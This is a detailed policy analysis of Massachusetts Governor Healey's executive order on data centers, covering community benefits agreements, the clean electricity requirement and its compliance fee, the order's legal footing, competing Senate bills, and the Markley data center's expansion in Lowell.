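The power to refuse a data center gives a community bargaining power. Suppose a site is worth $60 million more to a company than its next-best option. A town with a veto could in theory ask for nearly $60 million in benefits, because the company would come out slightly ahead by paying. If the town had by-right zoning and no veto, the company would pay only to avoid the delay and bad publicity the town could cause.

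The developer's alternatives also limit what a town can get. If a site 20 miles away is worth only $5 million less to the developer, the town can get at most $5 million. A town that demands more loses the project, which hurts the town only if it was bluffing and wanted the data center.

Companies can also build in another state. Electricity is expensive in Massachusetts, so a company that only needs cheap computing has little reason to build there. One that comes anyway probably has a reason to be near Boston's hospitals, banks or laboratories. That should give Massachusetts as a whole some bargaining power, but towns can still undercut each other. The order applies statewide, so they can't waive the agreement, but they can settle for one that offers them little.

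Poor towns are the most likely to settle for less. The office acknowledges in its standards that municipalities without resources often lack the "political and economic power to negotiate". It asks developers not to offer low-income communities significantly less than wealthier ones, but it sets no minimum. A city short of money for its schools may accept a few million dollars and a diesel plant that a rich suburb would refuse. A right to refuse helps such a city only if it can afford to turn down the money. The opinion article *Massachusetts must put communities before data center profits* (Mendes and Bejjani, 2026), published before the order, argued that polluting facilities burden working-class areas and people of color too heavily, and that residents should decide what happens in their communities.

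Towns can also lack the expertise to judge an offer. A town has to estimate how the project will affect its grid, water and tax base, then use those estimates to negotiate a contract. The company may already have negotiated many such deals. The Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground* (2026) draws on interviews with local officials, utility staff and advocates in several states. Even officials with years of data center experience said they had learned about benefits agreements only in the past six months, and most relied on informal calls to colleagues elsewhere.

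The World Resources Institute recommends making developers pay into a fund that towns and coalitions can use to hire their own lawyers, hydrologists and grid engineers. The Environmental Justice Office offers to support discussions on request, which is useful but awkward if the office later has to judge the result of discussions it supported.

### How these agreements have performed

Data center agreements are too new to show results, so research on them mostly covers the promises they contain. The evidence on results comes from older agreements for other kinds of projects. World Resources Institute reports that many of these failed to produce results because they used vague language, lacked independent monitoring or had weak enforcement, but it doesn't give a failure rate.

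The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, compared ten data center agreements, most of which have names other than "community benefits agreement", such as "development agreement". It had to obtain many of them through public records requests. Another of its articles, *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements*, explains that officials often negotiate behind closed doors under non-disclosure agreements. In Virginia, 25 of the 31 localities with data centers have signed non-disclosure agreements, according to the World Resources Institute.

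All ten contracts are between developers and local governments, and the World Resources Institute finds that agreements with community coalitions are still rare for data centers. The coalition-led negotiation that Massachusetts recommends has therefore hardly been tried in this industry.

Lancaster's agreement is the best known. It lasts 20 years and covers three data centers on two 75-acre campuses. The developers must pay $20.25 million, an average of about $1 million a year, split almost evenly between a community foundation and a city clean energy fund. Each campus may use no more than 20,000 gallons of city water a day, roughly what 65 households use. The developers also put up a $10 million letter of credit, which the city can draw on if they miss a clean energy requirement.

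The water limit is a good clause because anyone with a meter can check it. Others are weaker, according to Columbia Law School:

- The noise rule applies to each campus separately, so the two together might exceed it.
- Most of the air quality terms repeat duties that the developers already had by law.
- The developers can meet the clean energy requirement by buying certificates.
- The local hiring plan needs goals and "good faith efforts" but no minimum number of workers.

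It is also hard to tell whether $20.25 million is a good price, because the agreement does not state how much electricity the data centers will use. Byron, New York, a town of fewer than 3,000 people, negotiated almost $25 million over 20 years for a 280-megawatt solar farm. Lancaster got less for three AI data centers, which suggests it could have asked for more.

St. Louis partly protected itself against a shortfall in tax revenue. The city expects a data center in its Armory district to generate $432.3 million in local taxes over ten years, and from 2029 the developer must pay $15,000 for every $100,000 by which revenue falls short. If revenue were half what the city expects, the developer would owe about $32 million on a shortfall of about $216 million. The payment is modest, but the formula is clear enough to enforce. The agreement's clean energy clause is much weaker. It calls for "reasonable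 efforts" to get half the data center's energy from renewable sources within five years, with no real penalty for failing.

Even a precise contract can fail if the wrong company signs it. Developers sometimes create a separate company for a single data center. If that company goes bankrupt or sells the site, the community may have no one against whom it can enforce the contract. The World Resources Institute recommends that the parent company also sign, and that every obligation pass to any future buyer.

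State review could do the most good by catching problems a small town may not notice, such as a missing parent-company guarantee or a hiring clause without a number. The Environmental Justice Office will see every agreement in Massachusetts and can refuse the vague ones, but to do that it would have to treat its recommendations on deadlines, escrow and penalties as requirements. It would also need to consider what happens after signing, since some promises come due decades later. Several people told the Federation of American Scientists that they knew of no data center that had closed, so terms on cleaning up an abandoned site remain untested.

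An agreement also covers only one project. Officials the federation interviewed said it should supplement local zoning rules because it cannot fix a gap in them. AI Now Institute's *Considerations for Community Benefits Agreements* argues that such agreements "pale in comparison to legislation", which can protect everyone.

### The case for a pause

A week after Healey signed the order, Dwaign Tyndal argued in CommonWealth Beacon that Massachusetts should eliminate the tax exemption for data centers and pause new ones. Under the order, each community has to defend itself when a developer arrives, whereas a pause would protect every community, including those with the least money and expertise.

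Healey does not appear to have answered Tyndal directly. The closest she came was saying at the press conference that the state needed rules more than a moratorium. The two are closer on the tax exemption, since Healey said she "just didn't think that it was right" to apply it amid so much public concern.

Healey's answer on the moratorium would be stronger if the rules were finished. When the Kraft Group proposed its campus in Sutton, towns still had no state guide, and the March standards covered only energy projects. Local officials who spoke to the Federation of American Scientists advised others to decide whether, where and on what terms they want data centers before they meet with a developer. A short pause would have given Massachusetts towns time to do that.

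A long pause is harder to defend on grounds of local consent, because it would also stop data centers that their neighbors want. The order may work as a partial pause for now, since a cautious developer has reason to wait until the Environmental Justice Office shows what kind of agreement it will accept.

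## The clean energy requirement and the Ratepayer Protection Fund

Section 5 of the order requires a covered project, even one with local consent, to procure enough new clean generation to match its annual electricity use. A project that falls short must make an alternative compliance payment. The money goes into a Ratepayer Protection Fund, which the state will use to offset electricity supply costs for all ratepayers, according to Pierce Atwood.

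Healey described the payment as a stopgap. She wanted data centers to supply their own clean energy "on day one", GBH reported, and said those that couldn't would have to pay "until their own supply is in place".

In September, Ryan and Chediak wrote that the mandate "appears to be unique" among the states, though others were considering one. Pennsylvania also tells developers to bring their own power, but only a share of it has to be clean, and that share grows over time.

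### What counts as new clean electricity

The generation must be eligible under the state's Clean Energy Standard, which requires electricity suppliers to get a rising share of what they sell from clean sources. The share is 36 percent in 2026, 60 percent in 2030 and 80 percent in 2050, according to the regulation's text in MassDEP's *310 CMR 7.75 Public Hearing Draft to Final Redline* (2022). Suppliers use certificates to prove compliance, one for each megawatt-hour of clean generation.

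Wind and solar farms qualify, as do other technologies that meet limits on emissions and age, according to MassDEP's *Clean Energy Standard (CES) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2026). Nuclear plants and large dams that opened before 2011 fall under a separate standard meant to keep old plants contributing. A data center therefore could not comply by contracting with the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut.

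The order also requires the generation to be "incremental", a word that Pierce Atwood's summary does not define. A solar farm that opened in 2015 can be eligible under the standard, but a data center that bought its output in 2027 would add nothing to the region's supply. "Incremental" most naturally means that the company has to bring about generation that would not otherwise exist. This is hard to prove, because a utility might have bought the output of the same new wind farm if the data center had not. MassDEP could use a simpler test, such as counting only plants that open after a data center applies for its permits, but that test would still count some plants that would have been built anyway.

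MassDEP also has to decide whether the clean electricity that suppliers must already provide counts toward the requirement. If it does, a data center that buys from an ordinary supplier would have to match only the remaining 64 percent of its use in 2026 and 40 percent in 2030. The word "incremental" favors the stricter reading, under which the data center would have to match all of its use.

A new power line from Quebec, which began delivering in January 2026, raises a similar problem. Its contracts call for 9.45 million megawatt-hours a year, more than a fifth of the state's retail sales. Suppliers can save only a limited number of the line's certificates for later years. Based on MassDEP's figures, and assuming that sales match those of 2023, the certificates that suppliers could neither use nor save came to more than three million megawatt-hours by October, enough to cover four 100-megawatt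 data centers. Letting companies claim these surplus certificates would make compliance cheap without producing any more power.

### Matching over a year or hour by hour

A 100-megawatt data center running at an average of 80 percent of its peak uses 700,800 megawatt-hours a year (100 megawatts × 0.8 × 8,760 hours). A solar farm that averages 16 percent of its maximum output would need a capacity of 500 megawatts to generate the same amount.

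On a sunny June day, that solar farm could produce about six times as much power as the data center used. At night it would produce nothing, and the data center would draw 80 megawatts from other plants, many of which burn gas. The annual totals would still match, so the company would owe no payment.

Under hourly matching, the company would need clean generation in every hour it used electricity. It might add wind power and batteries to the solar farm, at a much higher cost. Spain is considering hourly requirements for data centers, according to TaiyangNews.

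Annual matching is easier to check, partly because the Clean Energy Standard already works by calendar year, but it does less for ratepayers. Electricity tends to be expensive on cold winter evenings, when demand is high and solar panels produce nothing. A data center could comply fully while adding to demand at those times.

### What the payment could cost

MassDEP has until December 31, 2026 to set up the payment. It does not appear to have published a rate or a draft by early December, and its November guidance on the Clean Energy Standard lists no payment for data centers.

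The closest comparison is the $35 per megawatt-hour that suppliers pay when they don't meet the Clean Energy Standard, though MassDEP could choose a different figure for data centers. The payment under the state's older renewable energy standard is $40, according to the Massachusetts Department of Energy Resources' *Notices and Updates*.

The table shows what a 100-megawatt data center would pay each year at several rates if it used 700,800 megawatt-hours and procured no clean electricity. Each additional $10 per megawatt-hour adds about $7 million a year.

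| Payment per megawatt-hour | Added cost per kilowatt-hour | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1 cent | $7.0 million |
| $20 | 2 cents | $14.0 million |
| $35 (what suppliers pay under the Clean Energy Standard) | 3.5 cents | $24.5 million |
| $50 | 5 cents | $35.0 million |

Commercial electricity in Massachusetts already costs about nine cents per kilowatt-hour more than the national average. For this data center, the difference comes to about $63 million a year, though very large customers probably face a smaller gap. A $35 payment would increase the nine-cent difference by roughly 40 percent.

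At the Sutton campus's price of $16 billion for 900 megawatts, a 100-megawatt data center would cost about $1.8 billion to build. The $24.5 million payment is 1.4 percent of that.

The rate also limits what a company will spend on new supply. If power from a new wind farm costs $20 per megawatt-hour more than ordinary power, a company facing a $35 payment saves money by signing a contract with the wind farm. If the wind power costs $50 more, the company saves money by making the payment instead.

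Unless MassDEP writes an exception, a company that builds its own gas plant would also owe the payment on the power it generates. The plant would reduce what the data center takes from the grid, but the order measures the data center's total consumption, and gas generation is not clean.

### Whether data centers raise other customers' bills

When she signed the order, Healey said that the state could not let data centers take energy "away from the rest of us", Ryan and Chediak reported. Rebecca Tepper, the state's energy and environment secretary, said that ratepayers in other states had paid for data centers, according to the Massachusetts Municipal Association. The Union of Concerned Scientists called the mandate a win for people's health and the environment.

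Data centers can raise bills in two ways, as Green Energy Consumers Alliance's *What is Massachusetts Doing About Data Centers?* explains:

- **Grid costs.** A large new customer may need substations and power lines. Utilities are supposed to charge industrial customers for the costs they cause, but the alliance says this doesn't always happen.
- **Supply costs.** New demand raises the wholesale price of electricity for everyone. The grid operator calls on the cheapest power plants first, and the most expensive one it needs sets the price for all of them.

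The fund addresses only supply costs. The Department of Public Utilities, the state's utility regulator, is to address grid costs by developing special rates for very large customers.

The alliance, which advocates for clean energy in Massachusetts and Rhode Island, says new data centers have added tens of billions of dollars to electricity costs in PJM, the regional grid that stretches from Delaware to Chicago. New England has avoided much of this increase, but the alliance warns that data center companies could turn to the region as places with cheaper power fill up.

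Evidence from Massachusetts is thin because the state has few large data centers. Senator Vanna Howard told colleagues that electric bills had risen by more than 50 percent for some residents near the Lowell data center, according to the Greenfield Recorder. The data center is unlikely to explain most of that increase. Wholesale prices depend mainly on supply and demand across New England, so one site's effect on them would show up in bills across the region, not just near the site.

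A large customer can also lower other people's bills. Much of what a utility charges covers the fixed cost of poles, wires and substations. A data center pays part of that cost without adding much to it if the grid has spare capacity. This benefit shrinks or disappears if the utility has to build new equipment or the region is short of power.

The fund might not make up for a rise in supply costs. At $35, the 100-megawatt data center would pay the fund $24.5 million a year. Spread over the state's 2025 retail sales of about 44.8 million megawatt-hours, that is 55 cents per megawatt-hour, or about $4 a year for a household that uses 600 kilowatt-hours a month. If the data center raised electricity prices in Massachusetts by more than that, or about 0.2 percent, other customers would lose more than they got back. That is a small increase for a data center to cause when its use equals 1.6 percent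 of the state's sales. Customers elsewhere in New England would also pay the higher wholesale price, but the fund is only for Massachusetts ratepayers.

New generation would hold prices down more than payments into the Ratepayer Protection Fund would, because it adds supply to the market. The requirement therefore protects ratepayers best when companies procure clean power instead of paying.

### Why companies may pay instead

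New clean power is hard to get. Ryan and Chediak report that President Trump's campaign against offshore wind has put the state's offshore wind plans at risk. In the Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Executive Order No. 654* (2026), signed in March, Healey blamed federal tariffs and other policies for holding back clean energy and warned that federal tax credits would soon expire.

The March order set a goal of 10 gigawatts of new energy resources by the end of 2035. New supply would account for 6.5 gigawatts of that, including 4 gigawatts of solar. The rest would come from managing demand, for example by shifting when electric cars charge.

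A single campus could use up much of this. The Kraft Group's 900 megawatts in Sutton would use 6.3 million megawatt-hours a year at 80 percent average load, equal to 14 percent of the state's retail sales in 2025. Matching that with solar alone would require about 4,500 megawatts of panels, more than the state's solar goal for 2035. The company could buy clean power from elsewhere in New England, but it would compete with utilities that need that power to meet their own requirements. Without a new supply of that size, it would owe about $221 million a year at a rate of $35 per megawatt-hour.

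Electricity suppliers already routinely make payments instead of obtaining clean power. In 2021, the Clean Energy Standard required them to get clean power for 4 percent of their sales beyond what the older renewable standard demanded. They used payments to cover 1.73 million of the roughly 1.8 million megawatt-hours required, and payments stayed at about that level through 2024. *Mass. Clean Energy Trust Funds Grow amid Project Financing Challenges* (Lamson, 2024) connected a "massive influx" of these payments to the growing difficulty of developing clean energy in New England.

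Suppliers won't need to make the payment for 2026, because new supply from the Quebec line, a major project that utilities contracted for under a 2016 law, covers the requirement. A data center company cannot count on a similar project being finished by the time its data center opens.

The regulation directs suppliers' payments under the Clean Energy Standard to climate programs, which can include new clean energy projects, while data centers' payments will go toward lowering bills. *Massachusetts shifts clean energy funds to help heat homes this winter* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that Healey moved some of the suppliers' payments to bill relief in October, when she declared an energy emergency and ordered home energy relief for low- and middle-income households. A House bill in the Massachusetts Legislature (2026) would return at least 70 percent of existing compliance payments to ratepayers.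 Bill relief helps families sooner, but it does not ease the shortage of clean power that leads companies to make these payments.

Pierce Atwood mentions no limit on how long a data center can keep paying. If MassDEP wants the payment to remain a stopgap, it could start with a low rate and raise it annually. A company waiting for a wind farm to open would then pay little, while one with no plans to procure clean power would pay more each year.

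### Whether developers will stay away

A high rate would make Massachusetts, already an expensive place to run a data center, even less attractive. The rate matters most to companies with a reason to be near Boston. For some of them, another 3.5 cents per kilowatt-hour could make another state the better choice.

The Kraft Group's proposal shows that the clean energy rule has not deterred everyone, but the proposal commits the company to little and came before anyone knew the rate.

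Uncertainty may deter developers as much as the cost. A company planning a 100-megawatt data center in December 2026 could not tell whether it would owe $7 million or $35 million a year, or whether its supplier's clean power would count. Lenders usually want to know both before they finance a building.

If developers do stay away, ratepayers would avoid the higher prices that Healey wants to protect them from. But towns that want the property tax revenue would miss out on it, and construction workers would lose the work of building the data centers.

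## Whether the order can bind, and the bills that would write it into law

A developer weighing those costs also has to judge whether the order would hold up in court. The governor imposed the requirement for a community benefits agreement, but the criteria for most permits come from statutes and from regulations that agencies wrote under them. A statute overrides the order if they conflict, so the order is legally stronger where the law lets an agency decide whether to grant a permit than where anyone who qualifies is entitled to one.

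### The governor's power over agencies

The legal case for the order begins with the governor's position as head of the executive branch. Statutes rarely settle every detail of a permit, so agencies decide what evidence to ask for, what conditions to attach and how to word their regulations. A governor can tell them how to use that discretion, and Section 2 does this by directing agencies to amend their regulations to match the framework.

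Massachusetts has a close precedent. In *Kain v. Department of Environmental Protection* (2016), the state's highest court, the Supreme Judicial Court, held that MassDEP had failed to write emissions limits that a 2008 climate law required. Governor Charlie Baker then ordered the department to write them. In 2017 it issued a cap on power plant emissions, along with the Clean Energy Standard. Power plant owners challenged the cap in *New England Power Generators Association v. Department of Environmental Protection* (2018). Baker's order had prompted the cap, but the court upheld it because the climate law gave MassDEP the power to impose it.

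This history best supports Healey's clean electricity requirement, which MassDEP could try to base on the same climate law. The parallel is imperfect because the Clean Energy Standard regulates companies that sell electricity, not buyers such as data centers.

The benefits agreement has less legal support. In *Desrosiers v. Governor* (2020), the court upheld Baker's pandemic restrictions because a statute, the Civil Defense Act, gave the governor emergency powers. Healey cited no statute for her order, only the state constitution. Pierce Atwood notes that an executive order "cannot unilaterally amend existing state or municipal law" or bypass the normal process for passing laws or adopting regulations.

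The fee for data centers without enough clean power raises a separate problem, because an agency cannot create a tax on its own. In *Emerson College v. Boston* (1984), the court struck down a city charge on certain buildings for extra fire protection. It reasoned that a fee covers a particular service to the person who pays it, while a tax raises money for the public at large. Payments that lower everyone's electricity bills look more like a tax. MassDEP could answer that data centers can avoid the fee by obtaining clean electricity, and that electricity suppliers have made similar payments for years.

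### The order's own limits

Section 2 of the order requires the agencies' new regulations to be "consistent with existing authorities", and Section 14 rules out any action that conflicts with state or federal law.

These clauses make it hard for a court to strike down the whole order, because an agency can always read it in a lawful way. They also weaken the order. If a statute entitles a developer to a permit, withholding it would break state law, so Section 14 releases the agency from the instruction to withhold.

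In its June framework, the *Statement of Expectations for Responsible Data Center Development and Operations in Massachusetts*, Healey's administration asked agencies to review their rules while "recognizing that, in some areas, additional legislative authority is needed". Healey issued the order less than three months later, without any new legislation.

### If MassDEP withheld an air permit

Suppose a developer plans a 60-megawatt data center on a site where local zoning allows it by right. Its backup generators meet every air quality standard and have the pollution controls that MassDEP's rules require. But nobody in the community will sign an agreement. MassDEP withholds its approval for that reason alone, and the developer goes to court.

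The developer would first need a decision to challenge. If MassDEP refused the application, the developer could appeal to the department's appeals office and then to the Superior Court, which can overturn a decision that exceeds an agency's authority or rests on a legal error. If MassDEP left the application open, the developer would have to ask a court to make the department decide.

A court would then look at the law on air permits before the order. Massachusetts courts generally ask whether a statute settles the question and, if it doesn't, whether the agency's reading is reasonable. That gives MassDEP a good deal of discretion over pollution, so it could defend requiring cleaner engines, fewer test runs or a taller exhaust stack. It would have much more trouble defending a decision to reject the same engines because the developer had not promised to pay for a library's solar panels.

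Section 1 took effect when Healey signed the order, before the agencies had amended their regulations. State law requires public notice and a chance to comment before an agency adopts a rule that applies generally, so a developer whom MassDEP turned away before those amendments could argue that the department was enforcing a rule it had never adopted. Amended regulations would remove this objection, but they would still need a statute to support them.

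The developer could also question the Environmental Justice Office's role. A 2024 Massachusetts Senate draft directed the office to write standards on the "potential use and applicability" of benefits agreements in developing energy infrastructure. "Potential use" suggests that the agreements are optional, and a data center that takes its power from the grid is not obviously energy infrastructure. The state could reply that a governor can give the office more work. That would justify asking the office for its opinion of an agreement, but it would not show that MassDEP can refuse an air permit because of that opinion.

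A federal claim would probably follow. In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a government cannot deny a land-use permit because the owner won't pay for something, unless the payment is connected to the project's effects and roughly proportional to them. The state's standards make that test harder to meet because they define community benefits as additional to mitigation. A developer could argue that it had already dealt with its pollution and that the state was asking for more than that.

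The state has some answers to that claim. Under its standards, benefits should be proportional to a project's impacts, and the developer negotiates the terms with the community instead of having an agency impose them. It is also uncertain whether the *Koontz* rule covers an air permit. But new legislation would not eliminate the claim, because the Supreme Court confirmed in *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024) that the same limits apply to legislatures.

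On these facts, the developer would probably win, at least while MassDEP's regulations are unchanged. It would be less likely to win if MassDEP had amended them and could give a reason related to air quality, such as the developer's refusal to discuss where the generators should go.

Winning in court might get the developer only a new decision under the ordinary air rules, months or years later. Many developers would rather settle. A $20.25 million agreement like Lancaster's would be about 2 percent of the cost of a 60-megawatt data center, assuming the same cost per megawatt as the Sutton campus. The order can therefore push developers to negotiate even if a court would not enforce it against them.

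Residents would be in a weaker position if the state broke its promise, for example if MassDEP approved the generators without an agreement. Executive orders usually give outsiders no right to sue, so the residents would have to sue over a violation of environmental or zoning law. Lowell residents were already suing the state over air permits for the Markley data center before Healey signed the order.

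New York's governor also used an executive order to restrict data center permits in 2026. *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026), a note on that order by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, includes uncertainty over litigation among its points. A Massachusetts developer whose data center needs no state permit would avoid the question of whether Healey's order can bind.

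### What a later governor could undo

A governor can revoke an executive order without the Legislature's approval, or leave it in place and tell agencies to accept weak agreements. State policy on data centers can change quickly, as Healey's reversal on the tax exemption showed.

The local consent rule seems more likely to survive a change of governor than the clean energy rule. Mike Minogue, Healey's Republican opponent in the November 2026 election, accepted local input but disagreed with her about energy supply. A governor with his views could keep the benefits agreement and drop the requirement for new clean electricity.

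Some effects would outlast the order. A benefits agreement that a developer has already signed remains a contract. Once an agency has amended its regulations, it has to go through public notice and comment again to repeal them, even under a new governor. The administration therefore has a reason to finish its regulations quickly, though only a statute would protect the policy from a governor who opposed it.

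### What the Senate's energy bill would do

The Legislature was working on data centers before Healey signed the order. She had proposed a broad energy affordability bill in 2025, and the House passed its own version, H.5175, in February 2026. Part of the debate was about Mass Save, the state's energy efficiency program. The bill kept the state's requirement to cut emissions to at least 50 percent below 1990 levels by 2030, according to WBUR (2026).

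The Senate passed its version 32 to 8 at the start of July, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *As AI boom reaches Massachusetts*. Senators had debated it as S.3143, and the clerk reprinted the amended text as S.3166.

Section 3 of the Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3166* (2026) would set conditions for the data center sales tax exemption, covering the same eight subjects as the framework, from energy supply to transparency. Senator John Velis, a Democrat from Westfield, called the data center amendment "a codification of what the governor passed a week before".

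That is true of the subjects but not of the penalty. A company that failed to meet the conditions would lose the tax exemption but could still get its permits, because Section 3 states that it does not change any permitting or zoning requirement. A developer who could do without the tax break could therefore ignore the conditions. The section also does not require a signed agreement, only "community engagement and community benefit commitments" that meet rules the state would write later.

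The bill could give the state longer-lasting control over companies than the order does. A company would have to meet the conditions to receive, keep or renew the exemption, and the state's economic development office could suspend or revoke it. An agency that can withhold a permit loses most of that power once it issues the permit. The threat of losing a tax break worth up to $30 million a year, as in the Westfield estimate, would give a company a strong reason to keep a promise on hiring or water use long after the building opened.

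The Gazette describes tougher terms in the Senate bill, including a phaseout of fossil fuel backup power and a requirement to sign benefits agreements. These terms closely match a separate amendment that Senator Vanna Howard offered three weeks later, so the Gazette's list probably reflects Howard's proposals more than the text of Section 3. Wolman (2026), in *A proposed moratorium on data centers hits resistance in Mass. Senate*, likewise describes the bill's terms as conditions for data centers to qualify for tax credits.

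The Senate rejected Velis's own amendment, which would have gone further on costs. It would have required data centers of 20 megawatts or more to pay the full cost of their electricity and water, and required utilities to track data center expenses separately.

### Howard's permit rule

Howard offered her amendment on July 23 to a different bill, on economic development. The Massachusetts Senate printed the amendment as S.3213, but it is no longer pending. The Senate rejected it by voice vote, according to Progressive Mass, an advocacy group that supported the amendment.

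The amendment is still the best guide to what the order could look like as a law, because it would have made compliance a condition of permits.

| | Healey's order | Senate energy bill, Section 3 | Howard's amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | In negotiations with the House | Rejected in July |
| Projects covered | New demand above 25 megawatts | Any data center seeking the tax exemption | New or expanded data centers with demand of at least 20 megawatts |
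| Penalty for not complying | No state permits | No tax exemption | No state or local permits, and no tax exemption |
| Community benefits | Agreement with key stakeholders | Commitments under rules the state would write | Plan and agreement under the existing state standards |
| Clean electricity | Enough new supply to match annual use, or a fee | Requirements the state would write | 100 percent new renewable supply, with no option to pay a fee |

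Howard's amendment included local permits, so it would have covered data centers that need nothing from the state. Almost any large building needs a local building or occupancy permit, so a developer could not have avoided the requirement by replacing diesel engines with batteries. The amendment would also have barred agencies from renewing permits for projects that failed to comply, giving the state a check on them after they opened.

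The amendment treated diesel backup more strictly than the order does. A developer would have had to show that solar panels and batteries were not feasible on the site before getting a permit for fossil fuel generators. It would then have had to replace those generators in stages, with batteries or other clean sources supplying 25 percent of backup needs by 2030, 50 percent by 2035 and 100 percent by 2040.

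Howard's plan would also have given utilities 90 days to propose special electricity rates for data centers, with minimum charges and exit fees. Those terms would have helped keep other customers from paying for equipment that a utility had built for a data center that closed early or used far less power than it had requested.

Howard's amendment would have given agencies clear authority to refuse a permit, but it would not have given a town's elected officials a clear right to refuse consent. It required a benefits agreement under the Environmental Justice Office's standards but did not specify who had to sign. A city council and a residents' coalition could have disputed whose signature was needed, as they could under Healey's order.

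### Moore's moratorium

Senator Michael Moore, a Democrat who represents areas in and around Worcester, tried twice to stop new data centers for a year. The Senate rejected his first proposal, an amendment to the energy bill, in a group with other amendments, and the Massachusetts Legislature (2026) records no separate vote count for it. The Senate also rejected his amendment on data centers' energy costs.

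In July Moore offered both proposals again as amendments to the economic development bill. Thirteen of the 40 senators signed on to the moratorium, eight short of a majority, but Moore believed it had wider support. He planned to ask for a roll call, which would put every senator on record. According to Wolman, Senate leaders told Moore that even if the moratorium passed, it would not survive negotiations with the House. Moore gave up, and the Massachusetts Legislature (2026) lists both amendments as withdrawn.

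According to Moore, the leaders saw little need for a moratorium because Massachusetts had not become a hub for data centers and the energy bill already addressed part of the problem. He called it "a contradiction" to argue that data centers were not coming while the state had a tax break to attract them. The Kraft Group proposed its Sutton campus four months later, which supports his argument. A one-year moratorium that took effect that summer would still have been in force then.

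Supporters of data centers argued that a pause would hurt the state's economy. Chris Anderson, president of the Massachusetts High Technology Council, a group of technology executives, said mandates that made data centers harder or costlier to build would send investment and jobs to other states. This objection also applies to the order, but less strongly, because developers can still build if they meet its conditions. Healey had said before the July debate that she did not support a moratorium.

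Moore said he would look for other bills to carry his proposal before the session ended.

### The January deadline

The energy bill went to a conference committee, a small group of legislators who negotiate a single text from the House and Senate versions. The committee first met in late July and signaled that talks could take months, according to CommonWealth Beacon's *Healey sounds alarm on energy costs but a legislative solution remains elusive*. Healey wrote to its members that week, urging them to reach a deal because residents "urgently need relief".

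Legislators had not reached an agreement by early December. Wolman (2026) reported in *'We’re at a sensitive moment'* on November 24 that the top negotiators were warning that the talks could fail. Legislative leaders were also trying to lower expectations for what they could finish. Legislators have until January 5, 2027, according to Canary Media's *Time is running out for Massachusetts’ big energy affordability bill*. If the session ends without an agreement, the bill dies and its supporters have to start over with a new Legislature.

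The Union of Concerned Scientists had asked legislators in August to add stronger data center protections to the bill. On the day Healey signed the order, the group said the order should serve as the "blueprint" for those protections. It wanted data centers to pay the costs they impose on the electricity grid and called for cumulative impact analyses, substantive benefits agreements and responsible labor practices.

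The Senate text would need major changes to make the order's main rule secure, because its Section 3 affects only the tax exemption. The committee would have to add a clause allowing agencies to refuse permits to data centers that have no agreement. The Senate rejected Howard's version of that rule in July, and negotiators are already struggling to agree, so they have little reason to add it.

Paula Garcia, who works on energy justice for the Union of Concerned Scientists, was still pressing for a bill in December. In *Massachusetts Needs to Stop Debating and Address the Energy Affordability Crisis Now*, Garcia (2026) described four months of apparent stalemate and wrote that the state had "zero protections" against ratepayers covering data centers' power costs. Her claim overlooks the order, which at least requires a fee for data centers without enough clean electricity. But MassDEP had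 not yet set the fee, and the special rates meant to protect other customers from grid costs were not in place either.

MassDEP's deadline for the fee is December 31, five days before the session ends. Legislators may therefore have to decide whether to write a clean electricity requirement into law before they know what the order's version will cost.

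## Lowell: a data center expanded over its neighbors' objections

Senator Howard, whose permit rule the Senate rejected, represents Lowell, where the Markley Group has spent a decade expanding a data center in a residential neighborhood. When reporters raised the case in September, Healey declined to speculate on how her order might have affected the data center's construction, according to The New Bedford Light. Judging by Markley's plans and permits, the order would probably have covered the original data center but none of the later expansions.

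### How the site grew

The data center stands on 14 acres between the Sacred Heart and Back Central neighborhoods, in a former Prince pasta factory that closed in 1997. Data Center Knowledge reported that Markley arrived in 2015 with plans for a 50-megawatt data center. The first phase opened with 50,000 of the building's roughly 350,000 square feet, according to Mission Critical Magazine.

The city wanted the project. GBH's *Court orders pause Lowell data center expansion* (2026) reports that the city council unanimously approved tax breaks that would save Markley an estimated $77 million over 20 years. In return, Markley promised to fill at least a quarter of its jobs through local hiring, according to the *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief and Petition for Review* (2026) in a lawsuit that the Conservation Law Foundation helped ten residents file. In April 2025 Markley told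 MassDEP that seven of its employees lived in Lowell. That is roughly 7 percent of the site's workforce of about 100, though the promise may also count people who live just outside the city.

Markley does not disclose how much electricity its Lowell data center uses, according to CBS News' *A rare look inside the largest data center in Massachusetts*. That is probably why news outlets disagree on whether that site or Markley's 30-megawatt Boston site is the state's largest.

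The number of backup generators better shows the data center's growth. Markley started with seven diesel generators. MassDEP approved four more in November 2023, and by March 2025 its approvals covered 19. In July 2025 it approved another eight, for a total of 27. MassDEP's *Recommended Final Decision* (2025) links that last expansion to clients' growing use of AI.

Markley has also bought property around the site. The residents believe it now owns all but one of the homes on Prince Avenue, along the data center's western edge. In December 2025 a company connected to Markley's chief executive bought a closed 85-megawatt power plant a third of a mile away.

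Some people nearby are glad Markley came. In RTL Today's *Noise, fumes, dust, and water mist* (2026), Louis Haas, a contractor who lives a few streets away, said the abandoned factory had been rife with drug use. The president of an office furniture company told planning officials that Markley had cleared trash and dilapidated buildings. CommonWealth Beacon reports that the city expects about $12 million in net taxes from Markley over 20 years.

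### Noise, exhaust and electric bills

Eileen Castle, 82, lives next door on land her great-great-grandparents bought. She told reporters that the data center had brought "nothing but noise", along with dust and mist from its cooling towers. She fears the mist could carry Legionnaires' disease, a severe pneumonia, and her grandchildren no longer swim in her pool. In WBUR's *Opposition to data centers grows in Mass. cities and towns*, Jake Fortes, whose home also borders the site, compared the constant rumble to an idling jet.

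Markley told reporters that its generators run only for five-minute weekly tests and produce about 44 decibels, "quieter than a soft conversation three feet away". It also said it tests its water for Legionnaires' twice a year.

Markley's noise figure doesn't settle the dispute because it covers the generators, while much of the noise that neighbors complain about comes from cooling equipment that runs all day. The figure also doesn't establish compliance without a background level for comparison. MassDEP's noise policy generally limits a source to 10 decibels above the background, so 44 decibels could comply beside a busy road but exceed the limit on a very quiet night.

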